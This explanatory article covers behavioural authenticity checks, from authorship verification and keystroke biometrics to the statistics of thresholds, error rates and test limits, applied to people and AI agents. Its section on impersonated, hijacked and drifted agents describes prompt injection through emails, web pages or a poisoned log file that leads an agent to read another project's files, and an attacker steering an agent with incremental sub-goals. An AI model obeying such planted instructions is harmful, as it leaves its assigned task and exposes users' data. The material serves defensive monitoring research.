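# Authenticity checks on unpredictable people and AI agents

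## What a behavioural authenticity check is

A behavioural authenticity check tests whether an output came from the person or system whose name it carries. It compares the output with what that source usually produces. The output can be a letter, a signature, a typing rhythm, or the series of actions an AI agent takes. An agent is a language model that software allows to act by itself, for example by opening files, sending messages and running programs.

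Suppose a message turns up in an office's shared mailbox, under a colleague's name, asking for a client's file. The colleague's messages are sometimes terse, sometimes chatty and sometimes formal. Anyone in the office can send from the mailbox, so the recipient has no credential or record of origin and can judge the message only by its wording. This message is terse, which hardly counts against it because the colleague is often terse, but a chatty or formal message would not have counted against it either. Most people in the office could write a message within the range the recipient has learned to expect.

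A style check is a test that uses only features of the output or behaviour, as the recipient's must. The genuine source is the person, model or agent that the output supposedly comes from, here the colleague, and an impostor is anyone else who writes under the colleague's name. Within-source variation is how much the colleague's own messages differ from one another, and between-source variation is how much different people's messages differ. A style check can help tell the colleague from an impostor when between-source variation is large compared with within-source variation.

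### From known samples to a verdict

The check begins with samples known to come from the genuine source. In *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey of methods for identifying writers, Wang (2026) says there must be enough samples, each should have a single author, and they should roughly match the questioned text in topic, genre, medium and date. Editing by another person or a language model changes the evidence. The checker can then pool the samples into one profile or compare the new text with each sample separately. Pooling reduces the effect of quirks in single messages, but it can mislead, because if a colleague is terse in some messages and chatty in others, the average is a middling style they never use.

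Next the checker turns each sample into features, which are things it can count or time. For a text, these might be the rates of very common words, the punctuation, the length of sentences, or short runs of letters. For typing, *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (Momeni and BabaAli, 2023) uses which keys the typist presses, how long they hold each one, and how much time passes between one key and the next. A neural network then converts the whole sequence into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for sequences from the same person and different lists for sequences from different people. For an agent, the features might be which tools it calls and in what order.

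The third step is a score for how far the new sample lies from the known ones. One old and simple score for texts is Burrows's Delta, which Wang describes as an average of differences in the use of frequent words. For each word i, the checker takes its rate fᵢ in a text, subtracts the average rate mᵢ across a comparison collection, and divides by the standard deviation sᵢ in that collection:

zᵢ = (fᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

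Delta = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(new) − zᵢ(known)|, summed over n words

A small Delta means similar habits. The scale sᵢ is calculated from the whole collection rather than from the colleague's own writing, so a gap of one unit adds the same amount to the score whether the colleague's use of that word hardly varies or varies widely from day to day.

Finally, the checker compares the score with a threshold and accepts or rejects. Halvani, Winter and Graner (2019), in *Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods*, say every method needs this decision rule, and they classify methods by where the rule comes from. Some methods set the threshold from the known author's texts alone. Others learn it from solved cases, some by the same author and some by different authors. A third group uses outside documents when judging the new case, to represent everyone except the author. Halvani and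 colleagues also point out that some methods use random steps, such as a random choice of features, and can return yes on one run and no on the next for the same pair of texts, which adds noise on top of any variation in the person's writing.

### Two errors and a threshold

A false rejection is a genuine output that the check flags as not genuine, in other words a false alarm. A false acceptance is an impostor's output that passes. For scores that rise with similarity (Delta runs the other way), the two rates at a threshold T are, following *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023):

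False rejection rate = genuine samples scoring below T ÷ all genuine samples

False acceptance rate = impostor samples scoring above T ÷ all impostor samples

Suppose a tester has 100 messages from the colleague and 100 from other people in the office. With the threshold at 0.60, ten of the colleague's messages score below it and four of the other messages score above it. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.55, both counts become seven. This 7% is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. It is convenient for comparing two checks, but a check can use a different threshold. Someone guarding client files, for example, might accept many false alarms to stop one forgery.

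Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged message is a forgery, because that also depends on what share of messages are forged. If one message in a thousand is forged and both error rates are 7%, the check flags about seventy-five genuine messages for every forgery it catches.

The false acceptance rate also depends on who the impostors are. Signature researchers distinguish random forgeries, where the tester submits another person's ordinary signature, from skilled forgeries, where someone has tried to copy the genuine signature. A low false acceptance rate for random forgeries does not guarantee a low rate for skilled ones. *Graph-Based Offline Signature Verification* (2019) uses a separate rate for each.

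Using the same threshold for everyone can cause errors even when each person is easy to recognise. Suppose one employee's genuine messages score between 0.80 and 0.95, and impostors writing under that name score below 0.70. A second employee's genuine messages score between 0.60 and 0.75, and impostors score below 0.50. A common threshold of 0.77 would reject everything the second employee writes, while personal thresholds of 0.75 and 0.55 would separate both employees from their impostors. *On the Design and Analysis of a Biometric Authentication System* (2019), which describes a login system based on typing, rejects a fixed threshold because genuine values can differ between users without making any of them harder to recognise.

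A personal threshold helps when someone's genuine scores are consistently higher or lower than other people's. It helps less with the colleague whose tone changes, because that colleague's genuine scores are spread out, and a threshold low enough to accept all of them also accepts more impostors. Setting a personal threshold also requires enough known samples to show where that person's scores usually lie.

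Published error rates also depend on this choice. *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection* (2016) distinguishes a global equal error rate from a subject rate. For the global rate, the tester pools everybody's trials and moves one threshold. For the subject rate, the tester finds each person's own equal error rate, then reports the mean and the spread. The mean alone can be very low even when the check fails badly for a few people.

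### Verification and attribution

The recipient of the message is asking a yes-or-no question about one person. This is authorship verification, which means deciding whether the author of a set of known texts also wrote a disputed one. Authorship attribution is the older task of picking the author from a list of candidates. If the recipient knew that only four people had been in the office that afternoon, and had samples from all four, the task would be attribution.

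The difference matters when a writer's style varies. Attribution only requires the colleague's samples to be closer to the message than the other three people's are, which may be true even if the colleague's style varies widely. Verification offers no other candidates for comparison, so the checker has to decide how much difference from the colleague's usual writing is too much. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2014* (2014), the task description for a text forensics competition, presents verification as the more demanding problem and one that forensic linguists often face.

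An attribution method that must choose from a list of candidates will pick the wrong person when the real author is not on it. Wang writes that such lists are often incomplete in historical, forensic and web-scale problems, and describes variants that can return "none of these" or no answer. Halvani and colleagues note that one can also break an attribution problem into a separate verification for each candidate, which helps when the true author may be missing.

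### Four ways a genuine source varies

Some variation is random from one output to the next. Nobody signs their name exactly the same way twice, and a language model usually draws each next word by chance from a set of likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers. More samples help by showing how much the outputs vary. But variation that looks random often has a cause that nobody recorded. Momeni and BabaAli mention that stress, fatigue, injury and keyboard design can alter a person's typing. A checker who records which keyboard was used can allow for its effect, but the effect of stress will probably still look random.

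A source may also have distinct styles for distinct settings. The colleague might be terse with warehouse staff and formal with clients, and consistent with each. Wang's survey covers topic, genre, social situation and input device as influences on style, and these can affect even features that seem unrelated to them. If most of a writer's known texts are about theatre, their profile will contain too much of the letter pair "th", and a check built on that profile will favor other people's texts about theatre over the writer's own texts about something else. It is more sensible to compare a new message with known texts from the same setting, provided the checker knows which setting the message belongs to.

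Change over time is a separate problem, because old samples stop being representative no matter how many there are. Linguists use the word idiolect for one person's own version of a language. Wang reports the linguist Andrea Nini's definition of an idiolect as a family of grammars indexed by time, G¹, G² and so on, instead of one fixed grammar. On that definition, the popular comparison with a fingerprint holds only within a particular period, and a profile from ten years ago no longer describes how the person writes.

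Lastly, a behavioural check assumes a single author, but several people or models may shape what is sent under one name. A press office, a ghost-writer or an assistant may write the messages, and a language model may polish every draft. The colleague's tone may change daily because two assistants write the colleague's messages. An agent's software may pass easy requests to one model and hard ones to another. In each case, the genuine source is a group, and a profile of the group will be loose enough to fit many outsiders.

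### What counts as the same agent

Before checking an AI agent's authenticity, the checker has to decide what counts as the genuine source, which is already clear when the source is a person. "The same agent" can mean the same underlying model, the same instructions, the same stored memory, or the same owner who answers for what it does, and some of these can change while others stay the same. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, leaves open which data are essential to an agent's identity, whether that identity is fixed or changes with the task, and how to tie it to a human being.

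Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as an identity record, a memory and a versioned body of code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model, the machine, the chat account and the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) as replaceable. An agent that moves from one company's model to another's, with proper authorization, remains the same agent even if its wording changes, so they consider behaviour an unreliable identifier. A matching name or serial number is not enough either, because if someone copies the agent's files to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier, and a further rule is needed to determine which of them may act.

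One can also define identity by behaviour. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) treats two states of an agent as the same if no attribute in a chosen set has changed by more than a chosen tolerance. The result depends on the attributes, the tolerances and the length of time considered. Wider tolerances make it easier to keep recognising an agent as it changes, but presumably also easier to mistake it for another. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) separates two questions that such a definition can confuse: whether a model can imitate a described role, and whether an identity that somebody installed and governs still belongs to this agent.

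The criteria can conflict, as they did in an incident from February 2026. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent called Paul that one day began to refer to Paul as somebody else and said it could not message its user. The software had stopped resending Paul's instructions when it resumed a session, although the conversation history was intact. This was the same agent by model, history and owner, but not by instructions. Whether an alarm at that moment would have been false depends on which criterion the operator had in mind, and every error rate reported for a check on agents depends on the choice of criterion in the same way.

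### Impersonated, hijacked and drifted agents

An agent is impersonated when a different system or person acts under its name. For example, a thief copies the access key of a company's purchasing agent and uses another program to place orders with it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software-security organization, includes this threat. One defense it recommends is to have a second model profile the agent's behaviour and look for deviations. That is a style check, and the terms "genuine source" and "impostor" apply literally here.

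They fit a hijacked agent badly, since it is still the same agent but now follows an intruder's instructions. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a research post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the usual method, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or other data that the agent will read while working. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) gives an example from a shared supercomputer. A user asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. A poisoned log file leads the agent to read the files of project B, which the user also has permission to read. No password has leaked and each action is within the rules, but the agent has left its task. Because the output comes from the genuine agent, a check of its source alone should pass it.

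A drifted agent is the same agent, but its behaviour has changed over time with no intruder involved. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, describes a financial analysis agent whose reports slide from the language of risk towards the language of opportunity, though nobody told it to change its tone. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists possible causes, including shifting inputs, feedback loops, altered settings and changes made by a vendor. Some of these can change an agent's behaviour overnight. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes gradual change in which no single step looks abnormal. A checker who compares each report only with the previous one may never notice this kind of drift.

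Slow change can also be deliberate. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker feeds an agent small sub-goals, one after another, until its plans have moved away from their original purpose. That agent has been hijacked, even if its record looks like drift.

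## How variation in the genuine source weakens a check

The argument against using style checks on unpredictable sources is that these checks accept whatever falls within the genuine source's usual range. The more a source varies, the wider that range is, and the more impostors fall inside it and pass. *LABBA* (2026), a proposal for a behavioural login system, similarly argues that fixed thresholds lead to more false rejections and more false acceptances when people's behaviour varies.

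The argument describes many simple checks correctly, but each of its steps has exceptions, and some of them are large.

### A worked example

Suppose a check scores each message by how unusual it is and flags every message above a threshold. The scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and their standard deviation (SD) measures how widely they spread around the average. The genuine source's scores average 0, while impostors' scores average 3 with an SD of 1. These numbers are invented, and only measurement can show how much real writers vary.

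A steady colleague's scores have an SD of 1. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 SDs above the mean, so a threshold of 1.645 wrongly rejects 5% of the colleague's messages. The impostors' average score is 1.355 above that threshold, but about 9% of their messages fall below it and pass. The power of the check, the probability that it flags an output that is not genuine, is therefore about 91%.

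A variable colleague has the same average but an SD of 3. To keep false rejections at 5%, the operator has to raise the threshold to 3 × 1.645, or about 4.9. That is nearly two SDs above the impostors' average, so about 97% of their messages pass. Power falls from 91% to 3% even though the impostors write exactly as before, and the check now flags the colleague's messages more often than the impostors'.

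The operator could leave the threshold at 1.645. Impostors then pass 9% of the time, as before, but about 29% of the variable colleague's own messages set off the alarm. At a fixed threshold, extra variation causes only false rejections. False acceptances rise when the operator raises the threshold to reject fewer genuine messages. A compromise makes both error rates worse than they would be with a less variable colleague, as *LABBA* describes. For example, a threshold of 3 flags 16% of the colleague's messages and passes half of the impostors'.

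### What the check accepts

The argument assumes that the accepted range is fitted to each source, as it is with a personal threshold. Personal thresholds usually work better than shared ones. In *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication For Collaborative Systems* (2009), the best typing check had an equal error rate of 9.78% with one threshold for everybody and 4.28% with individual thresholds. Momeni and BabaAli, using ten known samples of 50 characters per person, report that the same change lowered the rate from 0.134% to 0.019%. Such figures can overstate accuracy if testers pick each person's best threshold after seeing the scores.

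Personal thresholds are not best for everyone, either. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) compared three ways of setting thresholds for 736 typists. Personal thresholds worked best for 572, but at least one other method did better for the remaining 164. With personal thresholds, the average of the two error rates was about 1% across all typists but 18% for the worst one.

A check also does not have to accept everything in the genuine range. It can ask how much more likely the output is if the genuine source wrote it than if somebody else did, which is called a likelihood ratio. Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry (2020), in *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence*, study a simple version for evidence such as shoe prints. Each source has its own average, repeated samples from a source vary around that average with SD w, and the averages of different sources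 vary with SD b. For a source whose average is typical of the population, the largest likelihood ratio that a single output can reach works out as

√(1 + b²/w²)

If w is a fifth of b, the genuine source is about 5.1 times as likely as a random other source to produce a perfect match. The ratio falls to 1.4 if w equals b, and to 1.05 if w is three times b, which makes the match almost no evidence. The last case is like that of the colleague from the shared mailbox, whose terse message hardly counted either way.

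In the worked example, the likelihood ratio catches more of the impostors' messages than the threshold does, but still misses most of them. For the variable colleague, the best test with 5% false alarms flags only scores between about 3.0 and 3.7, which an impostor is most likely to produce relative to the colleague. It catches about 26% of impostors' messages, compared with 3% for the threshold. A message scoring 6 passes because this impostor almost never writes one like that and the colleague sometimes does. To use the rule, the checker needs to know how impostors write, which an operator guarding against strangers often does not.

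The checker usually computes the ratio from a single similarity score instead of the full evidence, which loses information. Garton and colleagues simulated how often the score-based ratio and the true ratio fell in the same band of evidential strength. For a typical source, the two ratios fell in the same band in 87% of same-source cases and 69% of different-source cases when w was a tenth of b, and in 93% and 96% when w was a hundredth of b. So variation in the source can weaken the evidence itself and also make the score-based ratio a less accurate summary of it.

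### Whether the range widens, and who falls inside it

Only variation that the checker cannot predict widens the range. If the variable colleague's style depends on the setting, the SD within any one setting might be only 1, with differences between settings accounting for most of the overall SD of 3. A checker who knows the setting can go back to a threshold of 1.645, measured from that setting's average. An impostor who scores 3 above that average again passes 9% of the time. The checker loses much of this gain if the impostor can choose which setting the message seems to belong to.

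Some evidence suggests that typing varies in predictable ways. In *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026), the day of the week was the most important feature in a model of how people type a fixed phrase, ahead of every keystroke timing. The paper attributes this to systematic changes in typing rhythm over the week. The ranking alone is weak evidence for that, because particular volunteers may have typed on particular days.

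The size of the variation matters less than its ratio to the difference the checker is looking for. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove that the power of the best test for a small change to a language model depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio, which compares how far the change moves the model's outputs with how much those outputs vary by chance. Reducing the chance variation can make this ratio worse, so a more variable output is sometimes better for detecting a change. Suppose the model's randomness is turned down almost to zero. If a prompt has one clear favourite for the next word, the model gives that word both before and after a small change, and the checker can't detect the change. If two words tie for first place, the model picks between them at random, and a tiny change is enough to make it pick the same one every time.

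A wider range of genuine behaviour lets in more impostors only if it extends towards the impostors' behaviour. If the colleague's greetings vary but their punctuation doesn't, the variation in greetings doesn't help an impostor who punctuates differently. An impostor whose scores averaged 12 would still fail the variable colleague's threshold of 4.9. Designers of behavioural logins therefore look for features that differ between people but stay consistent for each person. *BEACON* (2026), a dataset of mouse and keyboard recordings from 28 video game players, illustrates this with one player whose measurements stay in a narrow band while those of the other players spread widely.

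*The theoretical limits of biometry* (2023) gives a formula for the information that an output carries about identity, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. Entropy is the average surprise of the source's outputs to an observer who knows the source, and cross-entropy is their average surprise to an observer who expects an ordinary member of the population. When a source becomes more variable, its entropy rises, which tends to reduce the information, but cross-entropy can also rise, which increases it. For a normally distributed source centred on the population average, with a third of the population's spread, each output carries about 0.9 bits. With the same spread as the population, it carries none, so an erratic source is hardest to recognise when its outputs vary over the same range as everyone else's. With three times the population's spread, it carries about 4.2 bits, because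 the source often produces outputs that hardly anyone else would.

### When impostors are rare

When impostors are rare, most alarms are false, as they were with the office's forged messages. Variation in the genuine source makes an even larger share of them false. Suppose intruders have hijacked 10 of an agent's 10,000 sessions, each session gets one score, and the scores follow the worked example.

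| Agent and threshold | False rejections | Impostors passed | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (SD 1), 1.645 | 5% | 9% | 9 | 500 |
| Variable (SD 3), 4.9 | 5% | 97% | 0.3 | 500 |
| Variable (SD 3), 1.645 | 29% | 9% | 9 | 2,900 |

Even for the steady agent, fewer than 2% of alarms are real. The operator can raise that agent's threshold to 3.4, which cuts both false and true alarms to about three each, but the check then misses roughly two of every three hijacked sessions.

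*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through this calculation for a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. Even a detector that catches every trace needs a false-alarm rate as low as about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected a security officer to stop paying attention well before the share fell that low.

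At such low false-alarm rates, a check on a variable agent catches far fewer hijacked sessions than a check on a steady one. With a rate of one in 100,000, the steady agent's threshold is about 4.3, and the check still catches a tenth of the hijacked sessions. The variable agent's threshold is about 12.8, and the check catches practically none.

### What more data buys

A checker who has several messages can average their scores, and an average varies less than a single score. If the messages are independent, the average of n of them has an SD of SD/√n. For 5% false alarms, the threshold must lie 1.645 of these smaller SDs above the genuine mean. For 90% power, the impostor's mean must lie a further 1.282 of them above the threshold, assuming that the impostor varies as much as the genuine source. The two add up to 2.926, and squaring that gives the number of messages needed:

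n ≈ 8.6 × (SD/shift)²

Here the shift is the distance between the two means. For the steady colleague, with an SD of 1 and a shift of 3, one message is enough. The variable colleague's SD is three times as large, so the check needs nine messages, because the number required grows with the square of the SD. Five would be enough against the impostor in the worked example, who is less variable than the formula assumes. Nine messages may be easy to collect from a busy account, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to act on the first one.

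*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) applies the same formula to detecting whether a language model saw a test's questions during training. Its version allows for the model having seen only some of the questions. If an impostor writes one message in ten, the average shifts by a tenth as much, so the checker needs about a hundred times as many messages, roughly 95 for the steady colleague and 860 for the variable one.

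Shihab and colleagues also tested the formula. The ratio of shift to SD, measured in advance, predicted quite well how power would grow with the sample, but the sample sizes the formula gave were wrong in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. The formula relies on a normal approximation that breaks down in small samples, so it is unreliable when the sample size it gives is small. The researchers got usable numbers by simulating the test itself. The 8.6 rule is more reliable for seeing how the required number of messages grows than for deciding between five messages and nine.

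More messages help only as far as they are independent, and messages from one sitting often are not. The colleague may be in a bad mood all afternoon. Let a be the SD of the differences between whole sessions, and b the SD of messages within a session. The average of n messages from one session then has an SD of

√(a² + b²/n)

As n grows, b²/n approaches zero and the SD approaches a, but never falls below it. Suppose a is 2 and b is about 2.2, which gives the variable colleague's SD of 3. However many messages the checker averages from one session, the threshold for 5% false alarms stays above 3.29 (1.645 × 2). An impostor whose average settles at 3 therefore passes, however long the session lasts. Messages from other sessions help if the same impostor wrote them. Averaging over four long sessions halves the minimum SD to 1 and lowers the threshold to about 1.65, well below the impostor's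 average.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured such a floor in the evaluation of language models. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Here the problems correspond to sessions and the repeated runs to messages. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so further runs could add little. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the uncertainty in its score by only 14%.

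People may show the same pattern. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025), which tests logins based on brainwaves, reports that more samples reduce the error but the improvement slows after four. The √n rule already predicts some slowing, so this does not prove that there is a floor.

A checker with only one session cannot measure the floor, because one session contains no differences between sessions. Similarly, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that no analysis of test questions from a single source can estimate how much sources differ. A profile from one long session will make the colleague look steadier than they are, so the threshold will be too strict for the next session. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* reports an equal error rate of 24% for a typing profile from a single session and recommends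 enrolling people over ten sessions.

### The limit on any test

Averages and thresholds are only some of the possible tests, and a better one might do more with the same data. There is a limit that none can exceed. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Every test flags some set of outcomes. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of that set under the genuine source, and its power is the probability of the same set under the impostor. The two can differ by no more than the largest difference there is, so

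power ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

The same holds for tests that decide partly by chance. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) concludes that any test must sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common.

For the steady colleague the distance is 0.87, which limits power to 92% at 5% false alarms. The simple threshold already reached 91%, so a better test could add only about one percentage point. For the variable colleague the distance is 0.65, which limits power to 70% at the same false-alarm rate, but the best test achieves only 26%. The best test reaches its limit only at a false-alarm rate of 28%, where it catches 93% of impostors' messages. Someone who cannot accept that many false alarms will catch far fewer of these messages than the distance suggests.

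The limit applies to whatever the checker observes. For a batch of messages, the distance is between the distributions of whole batches, and it usually grows as the batch does. Shihab and colleagues give a version for a batch of m outputs of which a fraction f, on average, come from the other source:

power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½√((1 + f²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

An output's likelihood ratio is its probability under the impostor divided by its probability under the genuine source, and ρ is the standard deviation of this ratio over genuine outputs. If ρ is 1 and one message in ten comes from the impostor, a test on ten messages with a 5% false alarm rate can detect the impostor at most 21% of the time.

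The choice of features also matters, because two different distributions can look identical when the features are coarse (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*). An impostor who is undetectable by word counts may still be detectable by a feature the checker did not measure, so a low distance on one set of features does not prove that every style check would fail.

### Many legitimate ways of behaving

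The worked example treats the genuine source as one known distribution, but many sources have several legitimate ones. An operator may let an agent run in a brief, normal or detailed mode without recording which one is in use. The hypothesis that nothing is wrong then covers all three modes, and statisticians call it a composite null hypothesis. If the operator wants at most 5% false alarms, the check must meet that limit in every mode.

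An impostor who exactly matches the agent in any one mode, such as detailed mode, is then undetectable. The test flags the impostor exactly as often as it flags the agent in that mode, which is at most 5% of the time. Longer records do not help, because they match too. Even if the agent seldom uses that mode, the test cannot flag the impostor more often unless the operator accepts more false alarms when the agent does use it. An impostor who picks one of the three modes at random for each session is also flagged at most 5% of the time, because the overall rate is an average of three rates that are each at most 5%.

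Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, set out the general theorem, which goes back to the statisticians Lucien Le Cam and Charles Kraft. The largest gap between power and false-alarm rate that any test can guarantee is the smallest total variation distance between a mixture of the legitimate distributions and a mixture of the distributions that the test should detect. Each mode that the operator approves therefore adds both its own distribution and its mixtures with all the other approved modes to the legitimate side.

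The theorem needs a technical condition, which Larsson and colleagues remove. Their example of why the condition matters also shows how a second observation can help. In the example, the genuine source always produces the same number between 0 and 1, which the checker doesn't know, while an impostor picks a new number at random each time. From one output, no test can catch the impostor more often than it wrongly flags the source, since any number might be the source's own. A second output makes the test perfect, because only the impostor's numbers differ.

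When the agent keeps to one mode for a whole session, consistency over time can expose an impostor in the same way. If an impostor switches between brief and detailed from message to message, each message is one the agent might write, but the agent would not produce the whole session. The theorem does not cover this impostor because it applies only to mixtures of whole sessions, not of individual messages.

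Impostors who only come close to a legitimate mode are detectable, but perhaps slowly. *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (2025) deals with tests that keep collecting data until they have enough to raise an alarm. When the permitted false-alarm rate α is small, the average number of observations they need is at least about

log(1/α) ÷ D

where D is the relative entropy (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the impostor and the nearest legitimate distribution. With α at one in a thousand, the impostor in the worked example needs about 1.5 messages against the steady colleague. If the colleague had a second legitimate style with a mean of 2.5 and an SD of 1, the same impostor would need about 55. The colleague might use that second style once a year, and the number would be the same.

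An operator who will call any behaviour legitimate has no way to test authenticity. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), which addresses a different statistical problem, calls a hypothesis "untestable" when no valid test can detect any alternative at a rate above its false-alarm rate, and notes that the only remedy is to restrict what counts as legitimate. The difficulty also arises in practice when auditors check which language model a company is serving. In *API-TAIL* (2026), a threshold that had to allow for every legitimate randomness setting caught no substitutions in three of four tests, although modelling the setting restored much of the power to detect them.

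Uncertainty about the impostor can weaken a check just as much. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes a source whose outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two possible impostors, one that stays in the lower half and one that stays in the upper half. Each impostor is at a total variation distance of one half from the source. If a checker allows 5% false alarms and knows which impostor to expect, it can confine those false alarms to that impostor's half and catch it 10% of the time. At the same false alarm rate, no test on a single output can exceed 5% against both. Ten outputs would be enough to detect either impostor, because the genuine source stays in one half for ten outputs in a row only about once in 500 tries.

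### When too little variation exposes the impostor

Those two impostors are easy to catch over ten outputs because they vary less than the source does. This is the main exception to the argument that variation protects impostors. Suppose the variable colleague's scores have a mean of 0 and an SD of 3, and an impostor has learned to match that mean but has an SD of only 1. A check that flags the most extreme 5% of the colleague's messages would flag scores beyond 5.9 in either direction, which the impostor would almost never produce. Averaging the scores would not help either, because both means are the same.

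The spread of a batch does differ. OpenStax's *Test of a Single Variance* describes the standard test, which takes the sample variance s² of n scores and calculates

(n − 1)s²/σ²

where σ is the SD expected from the genuine source. The test can look for values that are too low as well as too high. With 20 messages and σ = 3, the genuine colleague gives a result below 10.1 only 5% of the time, which corresponds to a sample SD below about 2.2. An impostor with an SD of 1 falls below that almost every time, and would still do so more than 99.9% of the time if the operator allowed only one false alarm in a thousand. Even five messages would give 83% power at 5% false alarms. In this case the colleague's variability is what makes the check work, since a steady colleague with an SD of 1 would look just like the impostor.

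The test assumes that the scores are normally distributed and independent, and real messages may not meet either assumption. Minitab's *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test* warns that the method is extremely sensitive to departures from normality. The scores are not independent if the colleague varies mostly between sessions. In that case, 20 genuine messages from one afternoon will also have a low spread, and the test will wrongly flag them as an impostor's. The messages need to come from many sessions, or the checker needs to know how much the colleague varies within one.

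An impostor who knows about the test can also vary more on purpose. The variation has to be roughly as wide as the colleague's and, if the checker looks at where style changes, it has to appear in the same settings as the colleague's.

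## How much writers vary and what the variation shows

The standard deviations for the steady and variable colleagues in the worked example were made up. Measurements of real writers suggest that most people vary in a fairly orderly way, with a few regular styles that they use in different settings and that shift over the years. A checker who models those styles can recover some of the evidence lost to variation. Investigators have also treated the amount of variation as evidence, for example that several people share the writing, but they can easily read too much into it.

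### Consistency and distinctiveness

A writer is consistent if their own texts vary little, and distinctive if their texts differ from other people's. Someone who writes every message in the same bland office prose is consistent but not distinctive, so a style check will accept many of their coworkers' messages as theirs. Someone whose tone varies but whose punctuation is unusual is distinctive but not consistent.

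Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, measured both qualities for tens of thousands of people who reviewed products on Amazon or posted in Reddit's discussion communities. They trained a neural network to turn texts into lists of numbers, as Momeni and BabaAli did with typing, and then applied it to people whose writing was not in the training data. The Amazon texts were at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

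To measure distinctiveness, the study took one text per person and calculated the share of other people's texts that the network would have attributed to a different writer. The average was about 80%, so a check based on one short text would have accepted about 20% of random forgeries.

For consistency, they averaged the lists for all of one person's texts and calculated how closely each text pointed in the same direction as that average:

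consistency = (1/n) × Σ cos(vᵢ, v̄)

Here vᵢ is the list for text i, v̄ is the average list, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. People averaged about 0.8, while random sets of texts averaged about 0.4. The random figure is well above zero partly because each text is included in the average it is compared with. The most consistent reviewers kept to the same formatting, emoji and point of view, while the least consistent switched between formal and casual writing.

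People's consistency and distinctiveness scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if ranking people from most to least consistent also ranked them from most to least distinctive, was 0.078 on Amazon and 0.11 on Reddit. Noise may have hidden a somewhat stronger link, because each distinctiveness score is based on five random draws of a single text.

Zhu and Jurgens also divided the writers into thirds by consistency, trained a new network on each third, and tested all three networks on the same separate group of people. They report the probability that a network rates two random texts by one writer as more similar than two by different writers. On Reddit this was 0.767 after training on the most consistent third and 0.716 after training on the least consistent. On Amazon the gap was only about 0.01. So inconsistent writers make poorer training examples, at least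 on Reddit. The experiment doesn't show whether they are harder to verify, because the test group was the same each time.

### One style or several

Five years later, Zhu and Jurgens took part in a larger study, *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether it makes sense to model a writer as having a single style. The study used writing by 40,000 authors, 10,000 each from Reddit, novels, public mailing lists and Wikipedia, with at least 100 texts of at least 100 words per author. The researchers built a model of each author from 50 texts, used 25 more to choose the model's complexity, and tested it on the rest.

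In the attribution task, the system ranked all 40,000 authors for a new text and succeeded if the true author was among the top eight. Random guessing would succeed once in 5,000 tries. The simplest method looked for the author of the most similar known text. A second method described each author with a single average style and a spread around it, like a bell curve in many dimensions. A third used a mixture of one to seven such curves, called components, each with its own average and spread.

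About 21% of authors needed only one component. Another 61% needed two to four, most often two, and 18% needed five or more. Nearly 6% reached the limit of seven, so some of them might have needed more.

Suppose a colleague's terse messages average 8 words per sentence and their formal ones 24, with an SD of 2 in each style, and that half the messages are terse. Treating all the messages as one style gives an average of 16 words per sentence, with an SD of about 8.2. This makes a message averaging 16 words per sentence 1.6 times as probable as one averaging 8, although the colleague hardly ever writes messages that average 16. A mixture with two components, one for each style, makes the 8-word message about 1,500 times as probable as the 16-word one.

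A check that uses the mixture therefore rejects an impostor whose style falls between the colleague's two styles. A genuine terse message is also more than three times as probable under the mixture as under the single average, which makes it stronger evidence that the colleague wrote it. An impostor who writes 8-word sentences still passes, because the colleague writes them too.

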